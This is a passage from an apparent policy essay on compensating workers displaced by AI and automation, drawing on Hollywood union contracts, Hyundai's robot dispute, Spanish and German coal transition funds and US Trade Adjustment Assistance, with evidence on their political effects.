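The issues in the Hollywood strikes of 2023 included AI, pay and the fees that writers and actors receive when a programme is shown again. The writers' settlement barred AI from writing or rewriting scripts, as the contract defined those terms, and required studios to tell writers when they gave them AI-generated material (Fortune, 2023). Studios also could not use such material to reduce a writer's credit or the rights that go with it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *AI Related Terms of Hollywood Writer's Strike Settlement* (2023). A studio that hired someone to fix an AI-generated draft therefore could not pay that person less on the grounds that the software was the author.

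The actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio uses a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a performer. Terms for synthetic performers, which AI creates without copying a particular person, were harder to negotiate. The Los Angeles Times' *A 7% wage increase, new AI protections and other highlights* (2023) quotes the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, as saying that this part was settled only on the last day. A studio would have to notify the union if it used a synthetic performer. About 78% of voting members approved the contract, well below the share in the dockworkers' vote.

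When these contracts came up for renewal in 2026, many people expected the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, to ask for a "Tilly tax", named after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised AI actress. A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid a compensation fund the amount it would have paid a human. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the studios would not consider the tax because they had hardly begun to use synthetic performers.

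Instead, the studios agreed not to give a synthetic performer a role that a union member could play unless it brought "significant additional value", which the contract does not define. A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration, and the damages can exceed what a human would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland argues that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent. That may be true while synthetic performers are new, but a few rulings in the studios' favour would remove most of the uncertainty.

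Advertising already has a rule much closer to the Tilly tax. Under the 2025 commercials contract, a producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human lead must pay one and a half times the standard session fee, plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025). That removes much of the financial reason to replace an actor. The compensation also works as a tax on synthetic performers. Unlike a payment for accepting automation, it is meant to discourage their use.

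The writers' new AI terms were modest. Studios that license scripts to train a commercial AI system must tell the union, which can ask to discuss payment. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* mentions no right to receive any. The larger gain was at least $321 million in extra contributions to the writers' health fund, including $280 million of new money from the companies. In exchange, the union accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one (Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*).

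Neither union went on strike in 2026. Both had kept their 2023 protections, and perhaps their members were satisfied with them. But the writers' union also says the industry has shrunk, leaving fewer jobs and a strained health fund, and people who are short of work can't easily afford another strike. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that over 90% of voting actors approved their contract, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, half the 2023 turnout. Members may have been satisfied, exhausted or both.

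### Hyundai's robots

Hyundai Motor plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and later at other factories. In June 2026, more than 86% of the roughly 40,000 members of its South Korean union voted to authorise a strike. The union's demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and a bonus equal to 30% of the company's net profit, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

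Partial strikes at Hyundai began in July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Each member had stopped work for 60 hours by the time the two sides reached an agreement on 25 August. Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) cites industry estimates that Hyundai lost production of 55,200 vehicles and at least 2.3 trillion won in sales. The union valued the pay package at about 40 million won per member, somewhat under $30,000. Hyundai also promised 500 new technical jobs by 2028 and withdrew ten damages claims against the union.

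Hyundai and its union agreed to discuss jobs when the company rolls out new businesses (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026), and Hyundai promised to keep the union informed about new technology, but the workers did not get guaranteed employment. The deal passed with 61.55% of the vote. In September the company opened a training centre for Atlas robots in Georgia and confirmed that it planned to use about 25,000 of them worldwide over the next few years (Lee, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, 2026).

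Accounts differ on how far the strike was about robots. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, describes automation as one of the main obstacles to a deal. Herald Economy's list of the main disagreements includes pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, but not robots. Hyundai denied a connection in July, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*. The union had also struck the year before. Most likely, Hyundai paid to get its factories running again and postponed the argument about robots. The first robots will work in Georgia, where the South Korean union has no members who could strike.

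### Present members and future workers

Only current members vote on these agreements, which tend to protect them at the expense of people who might have joined later. In the example of the port with 1,000 workers, no current worker loses a job, but the port, which used to hire about 50 people a year, hires nobody for ten years. The 500 people it would have hired can't object, since no one knows who they would have been. In New York, excluding newcomers became law in 1966, when the authorities closed the register of dockworkers to them. The printers' lifetime guarantees likewise covered named people and did nothing to keep the trade open to new entrants.

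One defence of agreements that protect current workers but exclude newcomers is that newcomers lose much less. A 20-year-old who can't become a printer can learn another trade, while a 55-year-old printer has few other ways to earn a similar wage. This was a good argument in 1974, when young people could turn to many growing office jobs. It will be much weaker if AI leads accountancy firms, call centres, publishers and banks to stop recruiting at about the same time. The young people excluded by these agreements could still express their opposition by voting, even though they could not strike.

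Unions can bargain for future workers as well as current members. The port contract requires new hiring when employers bring in technology. Hyundai promised 500 jobs, though that is a small number for a workforce of about 40,000 and probably fewer than will retire over the same period. Yale's clerical union, by opposing a gradual loss of posts, is also defending jobs that its current members may never need.

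### Delays to new technology

An agreement can also delay the adoption of a useful machine. Suppose a crane costs $350,000 a year to own and run, and replaces four workers who cost $100,000 each. Installing it saves the port $50,000 a year. If the contract requires the port to hire one new worker for each crane, the port would lose $50,000 a year by installing it, so it will keep the old equipment. A ban on full automation until 2030 could have larger costs, which shippers and consumers would bear.

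The Pacific employers owed $5 million a year in the early 1960s however many machines they installed, so the payments gave them no reason to install fewer. A requirement to hire workers for each new crane, or to pay a fee for each synthetic actor, raises the cost of every addition. An employer or government that wants rapid change should therefore prefer a fixed fund, while a union that doubts the fund will be large enough will understandably prefer a charge that grows with the number of machines.

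An agreement should be judged against what would have happened without it. The New York printers kept most computerised typesetting out for a decade, and the publishers got it by guaranteeing jobs. Without an agreement, there may also be a long fight, as in the British miners' strike of 1984–85. A contract that allows half the machines now may bring them into use sooner than a decade of refusal or a long strike would.

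### Office workers without a union

The most serious limit of these agreements for AI is that they cover few workers. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the share is even lower in finance and professional services. Goldman Sachs sees AI doing the most damage among marketing staff, graphic designers and customer service workers. Most of them have nobody to negotiate for them, so they will probably get nothing, like the freelance illustrators in the earlier example.

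Coverage is much better in some countries. Most office workers in Sweden and Denmark belong to a union, partly because unions there have long run unemployment insurance. In Germany, staff can elect a works council even if they have no union, and when all but the smallest firms make large cuts, the council can usually insist on a plan for severance and other help. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board sets the terms. The council has little power to stop a firm from adopting the software, but it can secure compensation without staff having to threaten a strike.

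American office workers could organise too, as those at Yale and the *New York Times* have. But a union at a call centre would have less leverage than the dockworkers did. A port needs people to run its cranes, so a strike stops the cargo. A company whose software already answers most of its calls can get through a strike with longer waiting times, and may decide afterwards that it doesn't need the strikers back. Like the printers, office workers would probably get better terms by bargaining while their employers still depend on them.

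## Transition funds for regions that lose an industry

A town can become much poorer when its mine closes, even if the union wins good terms for every worker. Suppose the mine employs 1,000 people at €30,000 a year, and after it closes each of them receives 72% of that pay until pension age. Households then have €8.4 million a year less to spend, so shops and the council lose income, as in the earlier call-centre example. The garages and haulage firms that served the mine also lose their main customer.

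Young people who never worked at the mine lose too. If it used to hire 30 a year, most of those 30 will now move away to find work. The school shrinks, and house prices fall until people who want to leave can't sell for enough to buy anywhere else. Compensating the miners with a lump sum may even speed up the decline by making it easier for them to move.

### How a transition fund works

A transition fund is money set aside for the workers and communities of a region that loses an industry. National ministers usually negotiate it with unions, employers and regional governments. Some of the money pays for workers' early retirement, severance or retraining. The rest is spent on the region's industrial estates, railways and research centres, the clean-up of old mines, and grants to firms that promise jobs.

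Officials have to decide which towns qualify. If they draw the boundary too narrowly, they leave out nearby towns that supplied a closed mine, but including more towns leaves less money for each. They also have to decide who controls spending. A ministry can compare projects across the country, but a mayor is more likely to know that the town needs a bus to the hospital more than another business park. However, small councils often have nobody to write funding applications.

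Miners can receive severance pay on their last day at work, but a new industrial estate takes years to build. When the mine closes, most of what the fund offers the town is therefore still a promise, and residents may discount it heavily.

### Spain's coal agreement

Spanish coal mines had long depended on subsidies. In 2012 a conservative government cut the subsidies by more than 60%, and miners in the north went on strike for about two months. They blocked roads and railways and fired home-made rockets at the police. A 2010 European Union decision allowed Spain to keep subsidizing uncompetitive mines only if they were to close by the end of 2018.

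A Socialist government took office in June 2018, and its minister for ecological transition, Teresa Ribera, offered to negotiate the closures. The talks took six weeks. On 24 October the ministry signed an agreement with the mining employers' association, Carbunión, and the industrial branches of three unions, UGT, CCOO and USO. According to *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023), the agreement was to close 28 mines by the end of 2019 and provide €250 million in support for the mining areas between 2019 and 2027. About 1,677 miners and subcontractors were due to lose their jobs.

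Spain's *Real Decreto-ley 25/2018, de 21 de diciembre, de medidas urgentes* (BOE, 2018) set the terms for workers. Miners could retire at 48, counting hard years underground as extra age, or after 25 years of contributions to the miners' social security scheme. Until the normal pension age, they would receive 72% of their recent gross pay. Those with 20 to 24 years in the mines could also retire, on slightly less. Younger miners who left voluntarily got €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, so someone with eight years' service who earned €100 a day would receive €38,000.

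Only the mining companies' own staff qualified for these payments. Subcontractors' workers could join a job exchange, which offered training and help finding work, and they had priority for jobs restoring the old mine sites. The mining towns would get grants for new businesses, public buildings and environmental repairs. MITECO (2018), the ecological transition ministry, said the 2019 budget would put €100 million from the sale of carbon emission permits towards climate policy and the transition.

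### The effect on the Socialist vote

Spain held a general election on 28 April 2019, six months after the signing. Bolet and her co-authors used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how much the vote changed in 108 coal-mining municipalities and in 416 others in the same three provinces, Asturias, León and Teruel.

The Socialist vote rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the coal towns than in the others, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 3.1 points. This estimate assumes that, without the agreement, the Socialist vote would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The assumption is more plausible because the two groups had followed similar trends in the four elections from 2008 to 2016. The result also held when the coal towns were compared with every other municipality in Spain, and the Socialists' gain was slightly larger close to the mines.

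A gain of 1.8 points is small, but governments normally lose votes where people lose jobs. Bolet and colleagues cite Rickard's finding that governing parties in Spain lost 1.6 points in municipalities where a firm moved jobs abroad. If the Socialists would have lost as much by closing the mines without an agreement, the agreement gained them about 3.4 points. That is a guess, because Spain had no coal towns where the mines closed without compensation.

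The researchers also examined why the Socialists gained votes. If the payments to miners had been the reason, the party should have gained more where miners made up a larger share of the population, but it did not. This suggests that the investment promised to whole towns mattered more. However, the figures on where miners lived came from the 2011 census, and many of those miners had probably retired or moved by 2019.

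Unions are another possible reason. The Socialists gained about 1.8 points more in the coal towns of Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, than in those of León and Teruel, where about 20% did. But this compares one region with two others, and Asturias differs from them in many ways besides its unions.

The team interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the negotiations or watched them closely, and their accounts support both explanations. Union and business negotiators said that protection for individual workers and investment in the towns were both crucial to winning their support. They would have preferred later closures, but they respected Ribera for being open about the date. The unions held local assemblies to explain the deal, and coal union representatives publicly backed the Socialists shortly before the election. But people who negotiated a deal have reason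 to speak well of it, and none of this directly shows why ordinary residents voted as they did.

Bolet and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on individual voters and that something else, such as campaign spending, may have changed in the coal towns at the same time. They also say the case was favourable. The industry was tiny, uncompetitive and about to lose its subsidies, so the unions had little to gain by refusing. The governing party had close ties to those unions, and the state could easily afford the bill. In the bargaining formula, the miners' chance of stopping the closures and their acceptance price were both low.

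The government had spent very little of the money by April 2019, so the study measures how people responded to a negotiated promise, not to new jobs or buildings. It also can't separate the effect of the promised money from the effects of the negotiations or the unions' endorsement, because the same towns got all three.

The agreement seems to have prevented unrest like that of 2012. The mines closed, and coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022 (Lázaro Touza, Briones and colleagues, 2025, *From phasing-out to phasing-in*). But far fewer miners were left to strike by then, and those who remained had seen the 2012 strike fail.

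### Jobs and projects in Spain

Payments to individuals arrived fairly quickly. By September 2023, 327 miners had taken early retirement and 36 had taken severance, according to La Moncloa's *Vice-President Ribera reports on the Government of Spain's plans for Just Transition* (2023). The new retirees joined a much larger group from earlier coal plans. In 2023 the state paid €85.4 million to 2,080 early retirees, or about €41,000 each including social security contributions, and the last of them will reach pension age in 2044.

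The job exchange had mixed results. MITECO's *Finaliza con éxito el programa de apoyo al empleo a los excedentes* (2024) announced that 95% of participants were in work. Spain's Court of Auditors, whose report appears in BOE's *Resolución de 16 de abril de 2026, aprobada por la Comisión Mixta* (2026), counted only people who had held a contract for more than 180 days and found 201 of 308, or 65%. The ministry probably included people on shorter contracts.

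Of those 201 people, 109 worked for a state company that was restoring old mines with European recovery money, and their jobs end when the restoration does. The other 92 make up only 30% of the participants, and the auditors found no records of how long anyone stayed in work. Still, more than half of the participants were over 50 and lived in areas with few employers, so many might have found no work without the scheme.

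Money for the towns arrived more slowly. By the end of 2023, builders had completed 28% of the planned restoration work, against a target of 59%. Of 104 local infrastructure projects promised under the previous 2013–2018 coal plan, 63 were still unsettled, and 25 of those had not begun. A €50 million round of business grants came more than seven months late.

The government reported in 2023 that it had supported 279 business projects in the mining areas, which it expected to create 1,400 jobs. MITECO's *El ITJ concede 13,8 millones a 88 proyectos generadores de empleo* (2025) reported another 345 promised jobs, at a cost to the state of €40,000 each. MITECO's *Las zonas de Transición Justa afectadas por cierres de centrales térmicas* (2025) reported that companies had also committed to invest more than €6 billion in areas that were losing coal power stations. These jobs and investments are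 promises by firms, some of which might have invested without a grant.

The auditors could not say how much the money had achieved, because the Institute for Just Transition, which runs the scheme, had set few measurable targets. Lázaro Touza and colleagues describe 15 local agreements covering 197 municipalities, but the auditors found that the institute had signed only general protocols with the regions. The detailed local plans that the law called for, with timetables and commitments from each side, did not exist.

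The boundary also took in 72 municipalities, out of 197, where no resident had lost a job through the closures. One zone, around the Alcúdia power station in Mallorca, received none of the new grants. The number of businesses there had grown by 21.5% since 2012. Elsewhere, councils struggled with the paperwork, and officials had to return 84% of applications for infrastructure money for correction. Towns that had received money under the old scheme made up 37% of the successful applicants but received 53% of the money, so experience in applying probably helped a lot.

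In April 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the government to review whether the institute was effective and to dissolve it if it was not. A town that trusted the 2018 promises may therefore see the institute responsible for them dissolved before the agreement ends in 2027.

### Germany's coal exit

Germany spent far more on a slower exit from coal. In June 2018 the government appointed a commission of employers, unions, environmental groups, scientists and representatives of the coal regions, among others. In January 2019, 27 of its 28 voting members approved its report. The member who voted against it came from Welzow, a mining town in Lusatia, and objected that the plan did not guarantee the survival of a nearby village that might be destroyed to expand a mine.

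The commission recommended ending coal power by 2038 and giving the regions €40 billion over about 20 years. Parliament passed the necessary laws in July 2020. Up to €14 billion would go to projects chosen by the states and up to €26 billion to projects run by the federal government, such as railways and research institutes. Workers aged 58 or over could receive an allowance for up to five years until they drew a pension.

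The government also agreed to compensate plant owners, with €2.6 billion for RWE, which mines lignite (brown coal) in the Rhineland, and up to €1.75 billion for LEAG, which mines it in Lusatia. For hard-coal plants it held reverse auctions like those described earlier, and the first closed 11 plants for €317 million. Critics argued that rising carbon permit prices would have shut many of the lignite plants anyway, in which case taxpayers were compensating owners for losses the law had not caused.

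| | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs directly at stake | About 1,700 | About 20,000 in lignite |
| Time from start of talks to a deal | Six weeks | Seven months |
| Date for ending production | End of 2019 | 2038 at the latest |
| Money for the regions | €250 million | Up to €40 billion |
| Money per job at stake | About €150,000 | About €2 million |

Lusatia, on the Polish border, is due to receive about €17 billion of the total. About 8,000 people there worked directly in lignite when the commission met. The most visible result so far is a maintenance works in Cottbus for high-speed trains. Deutsche Bahn, the state railway, opened the first hall of the works in January 2024, less than two years after construction began, and planned 1,200 jobs on the site. The city also gained a state medical university in 2024.

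Support for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that opposes the coal exit, has risen despite this progress. In Görlitz, a constituency in the Saxon part of Lusatia, its vote share rose from about a third in the 2021 federal election to nearly half in 2025. In Saxony as a whole, it rose from about 25% to 37%, a similar increase. This crude comparison gives no sign that the money reduced support for the AfD, but Lusatia might have moved even further to the right without the funding.

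### Studies that isolate the effect of regional money

Better evidence comes from the European Union's regional funds, which have existed for decades. Regions whose economic output per person is below 75% of the EU average qualify for much more money than regions just above that threshold. This creates a natural experiment, because a region at 74% is otherwise very similar to one at 76%.

Using this cut-off, the economists Sascha Becker, Peter Egger and Maximilian von Ehrlich found in 2010 that the funds raised growth in output per person by about 1.6 percentage points a year, but they found no effect on employment. This is discouraging for a town that wants jobs, although these regions were poor for many reasons and most had not just lost an industry.

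In a study published in 2024, Robert Gold and Jakob Lehr of the Kiel Institute, a German economics research center, applied the same method to European elections. They found that the funds lowered the vote share of right-wing populist parties by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, close to the Spanish estimate. This is the strongest evidence that aid to regions can reduce political discontent.

Results from the United Kingdom suggest that the money reduces resistance only if it changes something people notice. Cornwall and the Welsh valleys received large sums from the EU and still voted to leave it in 2016. Riccardo Crescenzi, Marco Di Cataldo and Mara Giua compared British areas on either side of the eligibility boundary and found that the funds reduced hostility to the EU only where local job prospects had improved.

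Unlike these funds, the Just Transition Fund that the EU created in 2021 was meant to compensate for particular closures. It is worth nearly €20 billion, and governments must submit a plan for each affected territory before they can draw on it. The European Court of Auditors found in 2022 that earlier EU spending in seven coal regions had done little to create jobs. It is too early to judge the new fund's effect on votes, because the money has been slow to arrive. Spain, for example, awarded its first business grants from it only in mid-2024.

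### Why the results may have differed

The Spanish and German results contradict each other less than they appear to, because they measure different things at different times. The Spanish study measured support for a governing party six months after a deal, compared with similar towns. The German figures show support for an opposition party more than four years after the law, with no careful comparison group. A survey of Lusatia in the summer of 2019, or a repeat of the Spanish study in 2023, might have shown a smaller contrast.

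Both countries negotiated before closure, so negotiation alone can't explain the difference, but speed might. Spanish miners knew within weeks what they would get, and the mines shut within about a year, so there was little left to fight over. In Germany the exit has been an issue at every election since 2019, and the AfD can still promise to cancel it. But a slow exit gives workers time to retire and towns time to build. No study has compared fast and slow closures in a way that would settle the question.

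Trust in unions plausibly explains the Spanish gain, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one region and 11 interviews. The British results offer some evidence that visible local improvements matter. However, Spain's Socialists gained votes before any improvements were visible, and support for the AfD grew in Lusatia after the railway works opened.

Wider grievances probably matter a lot in Lusatia. Its lignite industry employed about 80,000 people in 1989 and fewer than 10,000 a decade or so later, after German reunification. Many families remember that collapse, and many of the young people who left never came back. Some economists, including Joachim Ragnitz of the ifo Institute in Dresden, argue that the region now lacks workers more than jobs. AfD voters also care about immigration, energy prices and the war in Ukraine. A new train works doesn't address these concerns, so the coal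 money may have satisfied people about coal without changing their vote.

In a 2023 Spanish survey described by Lázaro Touza and colleagues, almost 70% of respondents agreed that the government should invest in areas that lose out from climate change or climate policy, even if this left less for other projects.

### Whether AI losses are local enough

A transition fund works best when the losers live close together and everyone knows when their employer will close. Few of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are in this situation. Marketing staff and graphic designers work mostly in large cities, and researchers at Brookings estimated in 2025 that exposure to generative AI was highest in prosperous metropolitan areas such as San Jose. If 1,500 office jobs disappear in a city with a million jobs, the city loses 0.15% of its employment. That loss may seriously hurt the workers without putting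 the city in trouble, and a new business park would do little for them.

Call centres are the main exception. If the same 1,500 jobs disappear from a town with 10,000, the town loses 15% of its jobs, which is comparable to a mine closure. The problem is much larger in the Philippines, where call centres and other outsourced office services employ well over a million people, many of them around Manila and Cebu. Most of the companies that would save money by replacing these workers are in richer countries, so the Philippine government would have to pay for a fund without being able to tax most of the gains.

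A country could prepare for such cases with a rule that releases money once a town loses, say, 5% of its jobs within two years. Spain's experience supports setting such a threshold, since some towns there qualified even though the closures had affected less than 1% of their workforce. The rule would miss slow losses, such as when a large employer stops replacing people who leave. It also wouldn't settle how a town should spend the money. A town that used its grant to attract an insurance company's claims office might lose those jobs to AI a few years later and have to apply again.

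## Benefits and insurance for displaced workers

Most of the office workers whose jobs AI threatens have no union and live in cities too large for a transition fund to help much, so a government has to pay them individually to compensate them. Unemployment insurance already does this for laid-off workers, replacing part of their pay for a limited time whatever the cause of the layoff. Adjustment assistance provides further benefits and training only to workers who lost their jobs for a specified reason. The longest-running programme of this kind was American and covered workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade.

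### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

When President John F. Kennedy set out to cut tariffs in the early 1960s, he expected some American workers to lose their jobs to imports. His campaign promise to help them had won him union support, and Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in the same 1962 law that allowed the tariff cuts. The programme therefore fairly explicitly offered compensation in exchange for acceptance of the cuts.

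Any three laid-off workers, their union or a state agency could file a petition, which required little more than names, addresses and phone numbers. It went to an office in the Department of Labor, where one of 20 to 30 investigators had to find out whether trade had caused the layoffs. The investigator contacted the employer, the union and the employer's customers, who might have switched to a foreign supplier, and by law had 40 days to decide. If the investigator certified the group, each member could apply for benefits through a state office.

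The programme offered free training, income support for people who were still training when their unemployment insurance ran out, and money for job searches and moving. Later laws added a tax credit for health insurance and wage insurance for older workers. At its most generous, after 2009, the programme could support a worker in training for two and a half years.

Few of the intended recipients of US trade adjustment assistance ever qualified for it. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that officials approved none of the 26 petitions filed in the first six years, because Congress had written a strict causation test and officials applied it even more strictly. By the 1970s unions were calling the programme "burial insurance". Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981.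 Then the Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years.

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China cost as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Service workers, the group most like those now exposed to AI, became eligible only in 2009.

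Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. Since 1 July of that year, the department has accepted no petitions from newly laid-off workers and has handled only the cases of people it had already certified.

### What the programme did for workers

In 2012 the research firm Mathematica evaluated the programme for the Department of Labor by comparing recipients with unemployed people who had not taken part. After four years the recipients had almost caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings, but they had given up so much pay while training that Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Solon and Gramm, who oppose new programmes for workers displaced by AI, argue that earlier programmes did little for people changing jobs and that new ones could leave millions of people idle.

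The economist Benjamin Hyman reached a much more favourable result in 2018. Some investigators approved far more petitions than their colleagues did, even within the same industry, so workers whose petition reached a lenient investigator were more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Hyman used this difference to estimate that training through the programme raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, against roughly $10,000 of income lost during the course. The gains faded in states with short courses.

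Hyman's estimate deserves more weight. People who sign up for a long retraining course may have worse prospects than those who don't, and Mathematica's evaluators acknowledged that they might have missed such differences. They also followed workers for only four years, which included the Great Recession. But Hyman's result applies to people whose cases could have been either approved or denied, and can't be assumed to hold for the many who never petitioned.

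### Effects on votes and demands for tariffs

Political scientist Yotam Margalit studied the 2004 presidential election, using workers' petitions for government aid to measure where trade had eliminated jobs. Voters punished the president's party more for these losses than for other job losses. They punished it more heavily in areas where officials had denied aid to a larger share of applicants.

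Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You studied the 2016 election, in which Donald Trump campaigned against trade deals. They found that Trump won a smaller share of the vote in counties where officials had approved a larger share of the petitions, in both the Republican primary and the general election. The effect was statistically significant but modest. However, approval rates can differ between counties for reasons that also affect votes. For example, a county with an experienced union might file stronger petitions and also vote less for Trump.

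Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc studied requests for tariffs, which are closer to active resistance. An industry hurt by imports can ask the government for a tariff to protect its jobs, as an alternative to compensation for workers who lose them. Using 25 years of data, they found that counties with a stronger record of successful assistance petitions were less likely to produce requests for tariff relief. Rejected petitions had no such effect.

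Only approved petitions predicted fewer tariff requests. If the reason were that some counties preferred assistance to tariffs, rejected petitions should have predicted fewer requests too, since the people who filed them had shown the same preference. Approved and rejected cases may still have differed in how badly trade had hurt the firm, but this is some of the better evidence that compensating workers who have lost their jobs reduces attempts to block a change.

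### Slow decisions and the 2016 election

The department often missed its 40-day limit. In 2009 the average decision took 153 days, partly because the office had too few staff. Some workers waited a year or more. A worker could use up most of their unemployment benefits before learning whether the government would pay for a course.

Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, examined whether such delays changed votes. A declining town might have a complicated case that took longer and might be turning towards Trump anyway, so simply comparing places with long and short waits could mislead. The study therefore relied on how the office assigned petitions, which managers gave mainly to whoever had time and sometimes to whoever knew the company or industry. An investigator told an earlier researcher that location played no part in these assignments.

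Suppose two similar towns each lose a factory. One town's petition for benefits goes to an investigator who usually decides in 40 days, and the other's goes to one who usually takes 160. The towns have no influence over which investigator they get, so if the second town later swings further towards Trump, the longer wait is a plausible cause.

Balcazar and Lee used 56,777 petitions from 1991 to 2019 to estimate how slow each of 192 investigators was, after allowing for the year, industry, state and workload. A petition typically took 120 days longer with an investigator at the 75th percentile for slowness than with one at the 25th. They then averaged the slowness of the investigators who had handled each county's petitions, giving more weight to petitions that covered more workers, and compared the change in the Republican vote between earlier presidential elections and 2016.

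In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, an extra delay of about 100 days raised the Republican share by 2.8 percentage points compared with 2008 and 3 points compared with 2012. The effect was weaker elsewhere. Balcazar and Lee think unions spread the news, and union representatives told them that members discuss benefit claims at monthly meetings and in group chats. The effect was about the same whether or not the office eventually approved the petitions.

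These are large effects for a small programme. In a county with 50,000 voters, 3 points is 1,500 votes, which may well be more people than all its petitions covered. If so, most of the swing must have come from neighbours and fellow union members who were not covered themselves. That is possible, but it would be more convincing if the study were repeated for another election. Union strength is also not random, and counties with strong unions differ from others in many ways.

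It is also unclear what the voters objected to. In 2016 a vote for Trump was a vote against both trade deals and the party in the White House. In a large survey, union members in places with longer delays (about 72 extra days) were 4.4 points more likely to disapprove of the president, while other residents showed no clear change. The union members also became less supportive of American involvement abroad. But in a smaller survey, union members' views on trade policy did not change significantly. The delays may have turned people against the government more than against imports.

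Either reaction is a problem for a government that wants to introduce AI quickly. People who have seen a neighbour wait five months for an answer have good reason to doubt the next promise of compensation.

The delays were avoidable. The department cut its average processing time from 107 days in 2002 to 38 in 2003, when faster processing was a priority. By 2009 the recession had brought many more claims, and the office could not keep up. A programme for AI layoffs would face the same risk, because claims would rise fastest when it had no time to hire.

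### Unemployment benefits and populist voting

General benefits avoid the question of cause, so they can reach more people sooner. Researchers disagree about whether they also reduce political resistance.

Chase Foster and Jeffry Frieden compared voters in 17 western European countries and found less populist voting where support for the unemployed was generous, and more after governments cut it. In a 2019 article, Jane Gingrich studied workers in jobs exposed to automation, who are more likely than others to vote for the populist right. She found little sign that government compensation weakened this tendency, and in some cases more generous policies were associated with more populist voting among exposed workers.

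Stephanie Rickard, whose estimate for Spanish towns is discussed above, also studied the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in France. The fund pays for training, job-search help and allowances after large layoffs, so it is closer to the American trade programme than to ordinary unemployment benefits. She found a modest reduction in populist voting in places whose workers received this help.

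| Study | Help for workers | Whose votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Frieden | National support for the unemployed | Voters in 17 countries | Less populist voting with generous support, more after cuts |
| Gingrich | National compensation policies | Workers exposed to automation | Weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction |
| Rickard | Aid after particular mass layoffs | French areas with aided workers | Modest reduction |

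One likely reason for the split is that most workers exposed to automation still have their jobs. If 50 of 1,000 people in exposed occupations have been laid off, and generous benefits cut the populist vote among those 50 from 40% to 20%, the populist vote falls by ten votes, or one percentage point among the whole 1,000. A survey could easily miss a change that small. Rickard studied places where layoffs had definitely happened and money had arrived, so an effect was easier to find.

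Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. Denmark has some of Europe's most generous unemployment benefits, yet the populist Danish People's Party won 21% of the vote in 2015. Governments may spend more where workers are already insecure and angry, which would make compensation appear to increase populist support even if it reduced it. Populist parties in generous welfare states can also campaign to protect benefits from immigrants.

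People who lose a benefit know what they had and whom to blame. But the political effect of cuts is hard to isolate, because many European governments made them after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment was rising and voters had other reasons to be angry. Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) partly avoids this problem by comparing British districts that lost different amounts from the same national welfare cuts. Support for the UK Independence Party rose more in the districts that lost more. Those districts were also poorer to begin with, but Fetzer found a similar pattern when he followed individuals over time. The evidence that cutting benefits increases discontent therefore seems stronger than the evidence that raising them reduces it.

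The workers Gingrich studied are probably the best guide to AI for now, because in late 2026 far more accountants and copywriters fear AI than have lost jobs to it. Guaranteed compensation should in theory reassure them before anything happens, as it did the uncertain voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's example, but they would have to know about the benefit, expect to qualify and believe that it would still exist when they needed it. Many people in fossil-fuel regions lacked that confidence in government help.

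### Wage insurance

Displaced workers often find new jobs at lower pay. Unemployment insurance stops when they start the new job, although the loss in earnings may last for years. Wage insurance covers part of the difference between their old and new pay for a limited time.

The American trade programme offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between the old and new wage for up to two years, provided the new job paid no more than $50,000 (Marketplace, *the case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption*, 2024). The total could not exceed $10,000.

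A 52-year-old who earned $48,000 before her factory closed might get an immediate offer of $38,000 but think she will find a job at $46,000 if she looks for six months. While looking, she would get $400 a week in unemployment benefits, or $10,400 in all.

Without wage insurance, she would receive $76,000 over two years by accepting the offer and $79,400 by waiting. With wage insurance, accepting brings her total to $86,000, because the insurance pays her $5,000 a year, half the $10,000 gap between her old wage and the new one. If she waits, the gap is only $2,000, and insurance adds about $1,500 over the remaining 18 months, for a total of $80,900, so she has good reason to take the first job.

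That could leave her worse off in the third year, when the insurance has ended and she earns $8,000 less than she might have by waiting. But if she waits, the better job might never appear, or an employer might be wary of someone who has been out of work for six months.

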